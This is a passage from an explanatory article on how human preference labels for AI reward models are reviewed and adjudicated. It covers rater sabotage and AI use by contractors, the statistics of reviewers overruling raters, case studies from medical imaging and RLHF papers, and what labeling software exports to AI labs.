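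Prelec's original result applies to large groups who start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. The preference datasets described earlier have at most a handful of labels per pair, and with three raters an answer's actual share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Raters also have to spend time making the predictions. As with peer prediction, honesty is a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest too, and an honest label can still be wrong.

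### Raters who use AI or sabotage the labels

Two September 2026 reports by the news site 404 Media describe contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of people who read real users' requests, summarize what each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. One of their guides describes the desired style as "appropriately warm". A rater who isn't sure how warm that is has to guess what a reviewer would accept.

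The second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, which the rules forbid. According to the documents, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work and should not explain why they suspect AI, since raters could then hide it better. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

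If a rater lets a chatbot choose the better answer, the lab receives the chatbot's preference under the rater's name. Raters who use the same chatbot may also agree more often than they would on their own. The signs Cox lists would catch some of this, but they depend mostly on speed and written text. A rater who copied only the chatbot's choice, waited a few minutes and wrote a comment without help would leave few clues. An honest rater who works quickly might also attract suspicion and never learn why. The removals in this report were for using AI, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI's vendors remove raters for preferring the wrong answer.

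A fourth contractor told Cox that they had deliberately sabotaged their ratings, either choosing at random or picking the worst answer. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. This contractor had trained models for "various AI companies" and was not one of the three on OpenAI projects. The claim rests on one anonymous person's word. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* repeats it but credits 404 Media, so it isn't independent confirmation.

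### How much one rater or one reviewer can change

That doubt is reasonable in a large project. In the assumed project, each of the 200 raters labels 50 of the 10,000 pairs. If 60% of a rater's honest labels would favor A, always reporting B changes 30 of them, or 0.3% of the project's labels. Reversing every honest choice would change all 50, or 0.5%. One rater has more influence in a small specialty. If only four raters could read a particular language, each would supply a quarter of its labels.

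Review easily catches crude sabotage. A rater who always picks the worst answer will fail every attention test with an obvious answer. Choosing at random gives a rater about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten such tests with two options each.

A careful saboteur could answer the obvious pairs correctly and report B only on contested ones. In the earlier promotion example, the 40% of raters who consistently favor completeness would honestly report B on every pair, so 50 Bs in a row wouldn't identify the saboteur. A reviewer who removed everyone with that pattern would remove 80 honest people. Reviewers may not have time to look for subtler signs. One rater told Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan that the daily target was 65 images for raters and 250 for reviewers, which leaves a reviewer about two minutes per image in an eight-hour day.

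A reviewer can do more damage than a rater. Each of the ten reviewers in the assumed project handles 1,000 labels, of which about 600 favor A. If one reviewer changes half of the A labels in her queue to B, she alters about 300 labels, or 3% of the project. Ten raters would have to report B every time to have the same effect. The last column shows the difference in reward scores implied by the project's labels.

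| Who changes labels | Labels altered | Share of the project | Share for A afterwards | Score difference in favor of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| One rater who always reports B | 30 | 0.3% | 59.7% | 0.39 |
| One reviewer who changes half of the A labels in her queue | 300 | 3% | 57% | 0.28 |

These figures are the same whether the reviewer wants to distort the data or sincerely believes that the guidelines favor B. Someone who checked her decisions one at a time might find each defensible. Comparing queues would expose the pattern, though not her motive. In her queue, 30% of the labels delivered would favor A, compared with about 60% in the other nine. With 1,000 randomly assigned labels, chance typically moves a queue's share by only 1.5 percentage points.

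If her corrections led all 20 of her raters to report B every time, about 600 labels would change, or 6% of the project.

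## When does overruling a rater make the label better?

A reviewer who changes labels improves a dataset if most of her changes correct mistakes. She damages it if the raters were right, or if they were reporting their own preferences and the lab wanted to know those. The outcome depends on whether the question has a right answer and, if it does, on how much better than the raters she is at finding it.

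### What a second look can catch

Overruling is easiest to defend when a rater has missed an instruction. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told raters of multilingual answers to penalize any in the wrong language. If a request is written in Korean and a rater prefers a fluent English answer, the reviewer can point to the rule, and the rater would probably accept the correction.

People working through large batches also overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), raters labeled more than 10,000 texts for what they revealed about the speaker, such as sex or diet. An expert later rechecked a subset. The expert nearly always agreed with the labels the raters had applied, but for many labels the raters had found only about half of the cases that the expert found. For example, they missed "This doesn't look vegetarian!", in Italian. The raters probably missed a smaller share across the whole collection,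 because the subset concentrated on disagreements and the expert used refined guidelines.

In specialist subjects, a rater may be unable to see the mistake. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that judge answers about images, researchers paid experts $250 an hour to check answers to college-level questions. All of these answers reached the correct result, so a rater who only compared results with an answer key would have passed them. The researchers removed 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning.

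A reviewer can also add evidence without being an expert. The protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* requires people to use a search engine when a preference depends on facts, and to have a language model run the code when it depends on whether code works. A reviewer who makes these checks after a rater has guessed has a much better reason to change the label than one who only disagrees.

### Adjudicating photographs of the eye

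*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is one of the most detailed tests of adjudication. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, using five grades from no disease to the most severe form. Each specialist first graded the photographs alone. The three then discussed every photograph on which they had differed, partly in live sessions, until they all agreed.

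The researchers treated this consensus as the correct grade. Of 1,813 photographs, 210 had a consensus grade of "moderate" or worse. Each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of these, and a majority vote of their separate grades caught 88%. Only the discussion caught the other 25, and the majority had graded 22 of those as showing no disease. In all, the discussion changed 113 of the majority's grades, or 6%, and raised 97 of them.

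Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists graded the same photographs. Their majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 of them, and a retina specialist looked for the reason in each case. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 39 disagreements were over marks such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. Mistakes like these are good candidates for correction because someone who spots one can point to it on the photograph.

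The specialists spent some of the discussion settling definitions instead. They found that the official scale didn't always separate moderate from severe disease, so they agreed on sharper boundaries. They also discovered that some of them had been using a different rule for macular edema, a related condition, and regraded those photographs.

The effect of adjudication on the AI model is less clear. The researchers trained the model on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades and used another 3,737, with adjudicated grades, to choose settings such as image resolution. Judged against the consensus, the model's AUROC for separating moderate or worse disease from milder cases was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier model. But the new model also had more training photographs, higher resolution and a newer design, so the gain can't be credited to adjudication alone. Krause and colleagues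 leave the effect of training on adjudicated grades to future work. They did find that adjudicated grades gave steadier measurements, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the model had helped.

The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so if all three missed the same microaneurysm, the consensus did not correct the mistake.

### Tests on judgments of AI answers

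Projects that use adjudication for AI answers tend to report agreement instead of accuracy. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three people with PhDs ranked AI-written research reports, then discussed the rankings they disagreed on. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had a third, senior person settle disputes about which of two AI agents had handled a task better. It reports agreement before that step (kappa between 0.71 and 0.86), which doesn't measure how often the senior person was right.

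*RLTHF* (2025) comes closer to a test on preference labels, although a model did the overruling. The researchers reversed every label where the model preferred the other answer. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, and 20% in TL;DR, which compares summaries. They trained one chatbot on the original labels and another on the changed ones, and measured how often each beat the starting chatbot.

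| Dataset | Win rate with original labels | Win rate with changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR | 59.4% | 60.2% |

The researchers conclude that the changes corrected more wrong labels than they introduced. They may be right, but the result could also arise because reversing labels that don't fit a pattern makes the pattern easier to learn, whether the dissenting raters were careless or just in the minority. The win rate also depends on the judge's taste, and a judge who shares the majority's taste wouldn't notice what the minority had lost.

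*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about letting models overrule labels. The researchers sampled 50 of the comparisons that their ten best reward models most often got wrong on the RewardBench test. Three PhD students judged each one again, and their majority agreed with the original label 98% of the time. A vendor that let the models overrule these 50 labels would have made 49 of them wrong by the students' standard.

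### How often is the better judge wrong?

Suppose that a question has one right answer and one wrong one, that raters choose the right one 80% of the time and the reviewer 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The reviewer will then disagree with the rater on about 29 of every 100 labels. In 17 of these, the rater is wrong and the reviewer is right (0.2 × 0.85), and in the other 12, the rater is right and the reviewer is wrong (0.8 × 0.15).

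The reviewer is therefore right in 17 of 29 disagreements, or 59%, and 41% of her overrulings are mistakes. Overwriting still raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, but it takes 29 changes to gain five correct labels. In general, if the rater is right with probability a and the reviewer with probability b, then

P(reviewer is right when they disagree) = (1 − a)b ÷ [ (1 − a)b + a(1 − b) ]

This is above 50% only if b is greater than a, so a vendor needs to know that its reviewers are more accurate than its raters. Seven people assessed chatbots' behavior for *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026). They matched reference judgments between 69.5% and 82.0% of the time, and the project dropped the lowest scorer. If the same rates applied to independent judgments with two options, the best of the seven would be right in 67% of disagreements with the worst. If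 a vendor made the worst one the reviewer instead, that reviewer would be right in only 33%.

Asking more raters can work better than asking one reviewer. A majority of three independent raters is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The third rater is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens on 32% of items. Using the reviewer as an adjudicator in those cases gives the best result in the table.

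| Procedure | Share of labels that are right | Judgments per item |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 1 |
| One rater, with a reviewer who overwrites every label she disagrees with | 85% | 2 |
| Two raters, with a third rater if they disagree | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| Two raters, with the reviewer deciding if they disagree | 91.2% | 2.32 |

The retina specialists' results fit this pattern. If their misses had been independent, a majority vote would have caught 87% of the moderate or worse cases, close to the 88% it actually caught. But the consensus couldn't reveal misses that all three specialists shared, so their misses may look more independent than they were.

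Shared mistakes weaken a majority vote. Suppose that on 10% of items every rater makes the same mistake, perhaps because a team lead taught them all the same wrong rule. If each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time instead of 89.6%. Once the share of such items passes about 14%, the reviewer, who is right 85% of the time, is more accurate than the majority, unless she also believes the wrong rule, in which case nobody disagrees and the mistake stays in the label.

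A more expert reviewer makes a much bigger difference. A reviewer who is 95% accurate is right in 83% of her disagreements with a rater who is 80% accurate, and a majority vote would need seven such raters, working independently, to outperform her. In a difficult subject where raters are right only 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time, while the expert is right in 93% of her disagreements with a single rater. Adding more raters doesn't improve accuracy if they are all guessing.

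The calculation also assumes that the reviewer forms her own opinion, which is harder when she can already see the rater's choice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a similar situation, in which people reviewed language models' suggested labels on subjective tasks. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, when measured against the majority view of people who worked without suggestions. The models appeared to perform significantly better when measured against the reviewers' labels, because those labels had moved toward the suggestions. If seeing the rater's choice made the reviewer in the example abandon half of her overrulings at random, accuracy would be 82.5% instead of 85%. To avoid this effect, *WhoSaidIt* showed people the model's labels only after they had recorded their own.

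A reviewer who overrules raters less often can make the labels more accurate if the changes she stops making are mostly mistaken ones. Suppose she changes a label only when she can record a reason that someone else could check. If this rule prevents nine of her 12 mistaken changes and only five of her 17 good ones, accuracy rises to 89%.

### One prescribed view or many

All these percentages depend on there being a correct label. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes for labeling when people can reasonably disagree. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, regardless of their own. In descriptive labeling, raters give their own views, and the dataset records how those views vary.

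What a reviewer should do depends on the purpose of the labels. If the labels are prescriptive, a disagreement means someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and both are worth fixing. If they are descriptive, the disagreement may be what the lab wanted to find out, so the reviewer should correct slips and careless work but leave considered preferences alone.

Röttger and colleagues showed how much the instructions matter by having 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the labelers to three groups of 20.

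| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel that the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The group with the short definition was also asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, but its members agreed no more than those who gave personal opinions. Asking raters to apply a standard therefore had little effect on agreement until the researchers explained the standard in detail. A preference between two long answers may be harder to standardize than these yes-or-no labels.

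A lab has good reasons to want prescriptive labels. It may need its chatbot to refuse the same kinds of request every time, just as a social media company needs moderators to apply a single content policy. Written guidelines also let people outside the project see the chosen view and object to it. Prescriptive labeling helps the vendor measure and sell quality, because the vendor can train raters on the guidelines, count departures from them and show the customer a high agreement rate.

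But a reviewer can only enforce a view that somebody has chosen. Nobody has chosen one in the landlord case, so a reviewer who changes A to B adds her own preference to the dataset, even if the lab asked for prescriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets that neither apply one view consistently nor capture the range of views. A vendor could easily produce such a dataset by giving raters brief guidelines and letting each reviewer decide what the guidelines don't cover.

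### The case against a single truth

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty argue that most labeling projects wrongly assume every item has one correct label. Their examples come from medical texts, in which people labeled how two terms in a sentence were related. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a disease. Some people labeled the agents as a cause of the disease, while others labeled the disease as a side effect. Aroyo and Welty consider both readings reasonable and treat the disagreement as useful information about the sentence.

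They also argue that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving quality, by forcing people to make choices they don't believe in. One set of guidelines required raters to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital as saying that she was located there. A reviewer who enforced the rule would raise agreement while making the label a worse description of the sentence.

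*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap between agreement and quality in an experiment with five AI judges. A language model rewrote the parts of a scoring rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of text summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their scores came no closer to those of human raters. A vendor that clarifies its guidelines after each dispute could see its agreement rate rise in the same way, and the rise would not show whether its labels now reflect what people prefer.

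Aroyo and Welty also dispute the assumption that experts label better. On their medical sentences, the crowd was right 81% of the time and the experts 79%. The experts did better on some relations, such as whether a sentence described a diagnosis (89% against 72%). But they sometimes labeled a relation because they knew it was medically true, even though the sentence didn't express it. A knowledgeable reviewer can make the same mistake with preference labels, for example by favoring a technical answer that the user would find useless.

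Aroyo and Welty's strongest claim, that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics, goes too far to guide a reviewer. Whether a photograph shows a microaneurysm is a matter of fact, even if three doctors have to debate it. Aroyo and Welty's own method doesn't treat every dissent as valid either, since it marks people as low-quality workers if they consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone else.

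The weaker claim, that labeling projects often discard meaningful disagreement, is easier to defend. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which develops the same approach, criticizes majority votes for hiding real ambiguity in the material. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the field still falls into a "consensus trap" by treating human disagreement as technical noise.

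A vendor can't tell which questions have a right answer by counting disputes. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two language models labeled 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, and a person decided whenever the models disagreed. They disagreed on 41.4% of factual claims and 38.2% of subjective ones. Another language model had sorted the claims into the two types, so the small difference may not mean much, but factual claims clearly still led to disputes.

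### When trained raters and outsiders disagree

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of chatbot answers. The trained raters, whom the researchers call experts, were highly educated internal raters who had been through several rounds of training. For each pair, both groups recorded whether the first answer was better, worse or equally good. They agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the rest, one group recorded a tie and the other a preference.

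The researchers had no independent right answers for the pairs, so the 30% can't be taken as the outsiders' error rate. Training may have made the internal raters better at spotting mistakes, or it may have taught them the company's taste, and the 70% figure is compatible with both. Leaving ties aside, the rater and reviewer in the worked example, who are right 80% and 85% of the time, would agree on 71% of items. Two careful people from a population that splits 82 to 18 on every pair, with no right answer, would agree on 70%.

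Yan and colleagues then used an AI system, based mainly on GPT-4, to judge 85 pairs that a company team had picked, focusing on disagreements between the two groups. The system's choices matched the trained group's on 64% of these pairs and the outsiders' on 44%. These figures don't show which group was right, because GPT-4 and the trained raters may have favored the same kind of answer. It is also unfair to present the 64% as a drop from the outsiders' 70%, as the paper does, because the 85 pairs were deliberately difficult.

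If the company had let the trained group overwrite the outsiders' labels, about 63 of the 209 would have changed. The researchers would have needed pairs with checkable answers to find out whether those changes were corrections. For pairs without such answers, the company would first have had to decide whose preferences it wanted.

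## What can the AI lab see of a contested judgment?

A lab that knows whose preferences it wants can use that knowledge only if the labels it receives show where people disagreed. How much they show depends on what the vendor's software keeps, what the vendor exports and how the lab processes the file.

### Three deliveries of one comparison

Suppose three raters judge the two messages to the landlord. Two choose the shorter one, A, and one chooses the longer one, B. A reviewer who favors completeness changes both A labels to B and writes "prefer the more complete answer" each time. The vendor could deliver this item in three forms.

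| Delivery | What the file contains | What the lab can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The final label alone | B | The vendor settled on B. The item looks just like one on which everyone chose B from the start. |
| The final label with an agreement score | B, and either 33% or 100% | If the vendor calculated the score before review, the raters split 2–1, but either answer could have had the two votes. If it did so afterwards, the raters look unanimous. |
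| The full history | First labels A, A and B, two changes by one reviewer, and her reason | Most raters chose A, and one reviewer reversed the result by applying a rule that isn't in the guidelines. |

The score is the share of label pairs that match, so a 2–1 split gives one matching pair out of three, or 33%. If the reviewer had changed only one of the A labels, the majority would have switched from A to B, but the score would have stayed at 33%.

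With the full history, the lab can restore the first labels, check whether the same reviewer made the same change elsewhere, or add a rule to the guidelines. But three first labels are weak evidence of how a larger group would split. Three independent raters would disagree 72% of the time on a pair that divides people 60–40, and 27% of the time on one that divides them 90–10. A split among three raters therefore makes it more likely that people are closely divided, but doesn't prove it. The lab also can't tell from the history whether a rater chose B only because she expected the reviewer to reject A.

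### What labeling software stores and exports

According to the *Export glossary* of Labelbox, a company that sells labeling software, every export includes the labels, but a customer has to request the fields that show who made each label, how long people spent on labeling, review and rework, and the item's workflow history. That history lists each acceptance, rejection and return for rework, with the time and the person's email address, but not the reason.

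With all the optional fields, a lab could see that a reviewer had rejected a label and that someone had then spent 40 seconds reworking it, but not whether the choice had changed from A to B, because the glossary lists no field for a label's content before an edit. The optional fields are easy to get, since a sample export script from Labelbox turns them on.

In the paid edition of Label Studio, the export includes the reviewer's name and whether the reviewer accepted the label, according to HumanSignal's *Label Studio Task Format*. If the reviewer corrected the label, the listed fields don't include the rater's earlier version. However, HumanSignal's *List reviews* describes a separate request to the software that returns references to both versions. A lab with access to the project could use these references to look for the rater's label, but a lab that had received only the exported file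 would have to ask the vendor.

Default export settings also affect what the lab sees. According to HumanSignal's *Export annotations and data from Label Studio*, an export snapshot leaves out skipped labels unless the user asks for them. HumanSignal notes elsewhere that when a reviewer rejects a label and removes it from the queue, the software marks it as skipped, so a default snapshot would apparently omit it. The user can also remove everyone's personal details, or choose a compact format that drops the fields specific to Label Studio.

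Encord's export shows who last edited a label and when. It also contains an old status field that can show a finished item as still under review, so a lab that used this field to tell reviewed labels from unreviewed ones would misclassify some. RedBrick AI's *How Does Consensus Work?* describes a tool for labeling medical images. If several people label an image and no reviewer checks their work, the software exports the version that agrees best with the others by default. The customer can also export every version.

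These documents describe what the software can do, not what any vendor has sent to an AI lab.

### Not recorded, not delivered or not used

A disagreement may be missing from a lab's training data because nobody recorded it, because the vendor recorded it but didn't deliver it, or because the lab received it and didn't use it. The remedy is different in each case.

An AI lab can't see decisions that nobody wrote down. A team lead may settle a question aloud, and Miceli and colleagues found that image-labeling companies often left decisions undocumented. The lab also can't tell whether a second labeler would have disagreed if nobody asked one. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor to save money, and that more labels could have helped identify disagreements.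 A vendor's logs can't supply the missing labels, so the lab would have to pay someone to judge the pairs again.

When the vendor has a record, the lab can ask for it. According to HumanSignal, Label Studio's analytics show reviewers how their decisions divide between "accepted", "fixed+accepted" and "rejected". A vendor using the tool would therefore have a rough count of how often each reviewer changes labels, and could share it without handing over every item's history. The count is rough because "fixed+accepted" covers both fixing a detail and reversing a choice.

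Labs also discard information they already have. OpenAI's labeling interface encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as tied, but OpenAI dropped the ties when it trained the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let raters record how strong each preference was, then excluded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A tie or a weak preference can point to an item on which other people might choose differently, though it isn't itself a disagreement between people. A lab that has kept these records can use them without the vendor's help.

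### Agreement before and after review

If a vendor reports that two labels on the same pair match 68% of the time, the lab can't tell from this how contested the pairs were. Raters who split 80–20 would produce that figure without review, and so would raters who split 60–40 if a reviewer changed half of the minority's labels, as in the earlier calculations. Selecting labels that match can raise the figure further.

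Software can make it harder to know which stage a score describes. Labelbox recalculates an item's agreement score whenever someone creates, updates or deletes an annotation. If the reviewer in the landlord example edited the two A labels directly, the score would rise from 33% to 100%, and a lab that looked only at the final score would not know it had been lower.

HumanSignal advises managers that a dataset with more high-agreement tasks is likely to be of higher quality, and that clusters of low agreement scores may point to confusing tasks or unclear instructions. This advice is reasonable for first labels on questions with a right answer. But once a reviewer has changed the labels, a high score may only mean that the reviewer was consistent.

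An average agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across items. Leaving ties aside, a rate of about 73% could mean that every pair divides raters 84–16, or that raters are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 55%. The second dataset has far more contested items, but a lab that knew only the average couldn't tell the two apart.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured in 2022

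*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI hired both groups through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, but tested only the first group before hiring, partly on how well they agreed with its researchers. One possible reason the untested group agreed more is that the groups worked under different instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

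Unclear instructions don't seem to explain all of the disagreement. In an anonymous survey, all 19 raters who responded agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But these raters may have read the instructions differently without noticing, and about half of the team didn't respond.

Because most comparisons had only one label, these rates cover only the items that several people judged. In its account of data collection, OpenAI describes screening, training, written instructions and a shared chat room, but doesn't mention reviewers or adjudicators. It isn't clear whether Scale AI checked the labels first, so 72.6% could be the rate before or after review.

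The number of comparisons in such a dataset can also overstate how many judgments people made. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A person who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons, all reflecting that person's taste. OpenAI found that these comparisons were so closely related that its reward model overfitted when it shuffled them together and treated them as separate examples.

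*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons. This figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. The researchers suspected the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Anthropic had also excluded the weakest preferences from its datasets, so the sample probably left out many of the closest comparisons.

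Anthropic hired its raters directly on Mechanical Turk and Upwork and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its paper describes no review of individual labels, so the 63% agreement figure probably compares the researchers' judgments with the labels raters first gave.

The gap of about ten percentage points between the two companies doesn't show that OpenAI's raters were more careful. OpenAI compared raters who shared detailed instructions, while Anthropic compared its staff with people who had been told to use their own intuition. The companies also used different requests and models.

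### What later accounts disclose

NVIDIA has published more about its preference data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels and 0.878 after all the filters, which shows how much the filtering changed agreement. But "raw" here means before NVIDIA's filters. In the original HelpSteer2 project, Scale AI had put every annotation through at least two human reviews. If it treated the comparisons the same way, the 0.489 describes labels that reviewers had already checked, and it doesn't show how many they had changed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the published kappa of 0.890 describes labels that had already passed the filters.

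Scale AI gives customers reports with a composite score for a whole dataset, according to its 2026 account of its quality checks. The company lists the key metrics behind the score as diversity, relevance and naturalness, difficulty and similarity, and generalization. Disagreement between raters isn't among them, but customers may still receive that information separately, since Scale adapts its checks to each project.

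### Tests on the delivered labels

A lab without the vendor's logs can look for the effect of review by sending the same pairs to two vendors. Suppose raters at both vendors prefer the short answer 60% of the time. One vendor's reviewer favors the short answer, the other's favors the long one, and each changes 90% of the labels she disagrees with. Two labels for the same pair would match about 90% of the time if they came from the same vendor, but only about 10% of the time if they came from different vendors. Without review, both rates would be 52%.

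A large gap between the two rates is strong evidence that something within each vendor makes its labels alike. It doesn't show whether the cause is review, training or recruitment, or which vendor's labels are closer to its raters' own opinions. A small gap is harder to interpret, because if both reviewers favored the short answer, labels from different vendors would match 92% of the time and the lab might conclude that the item wasn't contested.

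OpenAI's second group of raters, who hadn't helped train InstructGPT, preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-3 models about as often as the training raters did. This suggests that InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But the second group came from the same vendors, so their ratings are weak evidence about the vendors' own influence.

The lab can also resubmit pairs to the same vendor months later, with new identifiers and the answers in reverse order. If 60% of the labels favored concise answers in March and 30% do in June, someone's reading of the guidelines has probably changed. With 100 resubmitted pairs and a different rater for each judgment, chance alone could move the share by up to 14 percentage points. The lab couldn't tell from a larger shift whether a team lead had made a ruling, the vendor had hired new people or the same raters had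 changed their minds. An unchanged share doesn't rule out heavy review, because a reviewer with a consistent preference would produce similar results both times.

The lab can also check whether labels cluster by batch or team if the file contains batch names or identifiers for the people involved. If each batch holds 100 randomly assigned pairs and 60% of all labels favor the concise answer, the share in a batch will typically differ from 60% by about 5 points by chance. If the labels within each batch have a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the typical difference rises to 12 points.

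This test works best when each batch has its own reviewer. If ten reviewers share every batch, their preferences will partly cancel out and the batches will look alike. As with the design effect, the test can miss a reading that all the reviewers have adopted under a shared lead, and sorting items by subject can create differences between batches that the reviewers did not cause.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind by dividing its raters into five groups, training a reward model on the labels of four groups and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this for each group. The models predicted the preferences of raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the groups had similar preferences. But all the raters had the same written instructions and could see OpenAI's answers in the same chat room, so the test couldn't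 detect an interpretation of the guidelines that they had all picked up from those answers.

### What a lab may already know

A lab may not need any of these tests if it runs the labeling project in its own software and invites the vendor's staff to work there, because it could then look at the dashboards and review records itself. In Label Studio, the organization that runs a project controls its review settings, and HumanSignal refers contractors with questions about review to that organization.

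Labs can also take part in the decisions. OpenAI wrote the InstructGPT guidelines and answered raters' questions about edge cases, so the raters' shared interpretations came partly from the lab. Anthropic corresponded with its raters by email and Slack, with no vendor in between.

A lab may also have good reasons to request only a final label. It may want prescriptive labels, which don't need to record what each rater would have preferred. Extra labels cost money, and a full history can contain workers' names and email addresses. The vendor could replace the names and addresses with codes, which would protect the workers and still let the lab compare reviewers.

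A lab may also have individual judgments that it doesn't publish. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had been released with only combined labels, but Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments for both.

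## How can review be run so that disagreement survives it?

A vendor can correct mistakes without erasing disagreement if it stores each correction alongside the original judgment. The six steps below show how. The evidence for them is uneven, and some of the best comes from breast-cancer screening and image labeling, not from preference labels.

### From first label to delivery

| Step | Distortion it reduces | Main cost |
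|---|---|---|
| Collect independent first labels, from several raters on at least some pairs | A contested pair with one label looks like any other pair | One more judgment for every extra label |
| Lock the first labels so that nobody can edit them | Overwriting and rework erase the rater's original choice | Slips stay in the file next to their corrections |
| Have the reviewer choose before seeing the rater's label | The reviewer drifts toward the label on the screen | Reviewers can no longer skim and approve |
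| Require a reason for every change | Reviewers replace opinions as if they were fixing mistakes | Extra time for each change |
| Rotate reviewers among raters | Raters learn one reviewer's taste | Reviewers know each rater's habits less well, and their feedback may conflict |
| Deliver the first labels, the reviewer's own choice and the final label | The lab mistakes agreement after review for agreement among raters | Larger files and more care with workers' privacy |

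In the landlord case, three raters choose A, A and B, and the software locks their labels. The reviewer sees the request and the two messages but no labels, and picks B. The software then shows her the raters' choices. She can still propose B as the final label, but she has to give a reason, and the honest reason is that the guidelines don't rank concision against completeness. The lab receives the raters' labels, her initial choice, the label she proposes and her reason.

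Locking doesn't stop raters from guessing what a reviewer wants before they submit. Rotating reviewers helps a little, because a rater who doesn't know who will check a label can't tailor it to that person. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) notes that reviewers who go through each person's work separately soon form a view of its quality. That helps them find careless raters, but it could also bias their judgment of the next label, so the vendor should hide raters' names too. However, rotation doesn't add new interpretations of the guidelines.

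In the assumed project, the vendor already pays for 20,000 judgments, a first label and a review for each of 10,000 pairs. Collecting three first labels on every pair would double that to 40,000. If reviewers instead chose without seeing the first label, the reviews already paid for would supply a second independent opinion on every pair. The vendor could then send a random 1,000 pairs to two more raters each, which would add 2,000 judgments, or 10%. The lab could use this sample to estimate how contested the project is overall, but not to identify which of the other 9,000 pairs are contested.

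### What hiding the first label changes

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't, using data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, a second reader who knew this was more likely to recall her too. Hiding the decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8% but didn't clearly change how many cancers the readers found. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1% when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible.

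The centers sent every disagreement to arbitration, so a second reader who went along with the first kept the case from an arbitrator. Similarly, when a reviewer can see a preference label and accepts it, the adjudicator never learns that anyone might have chosen differently.

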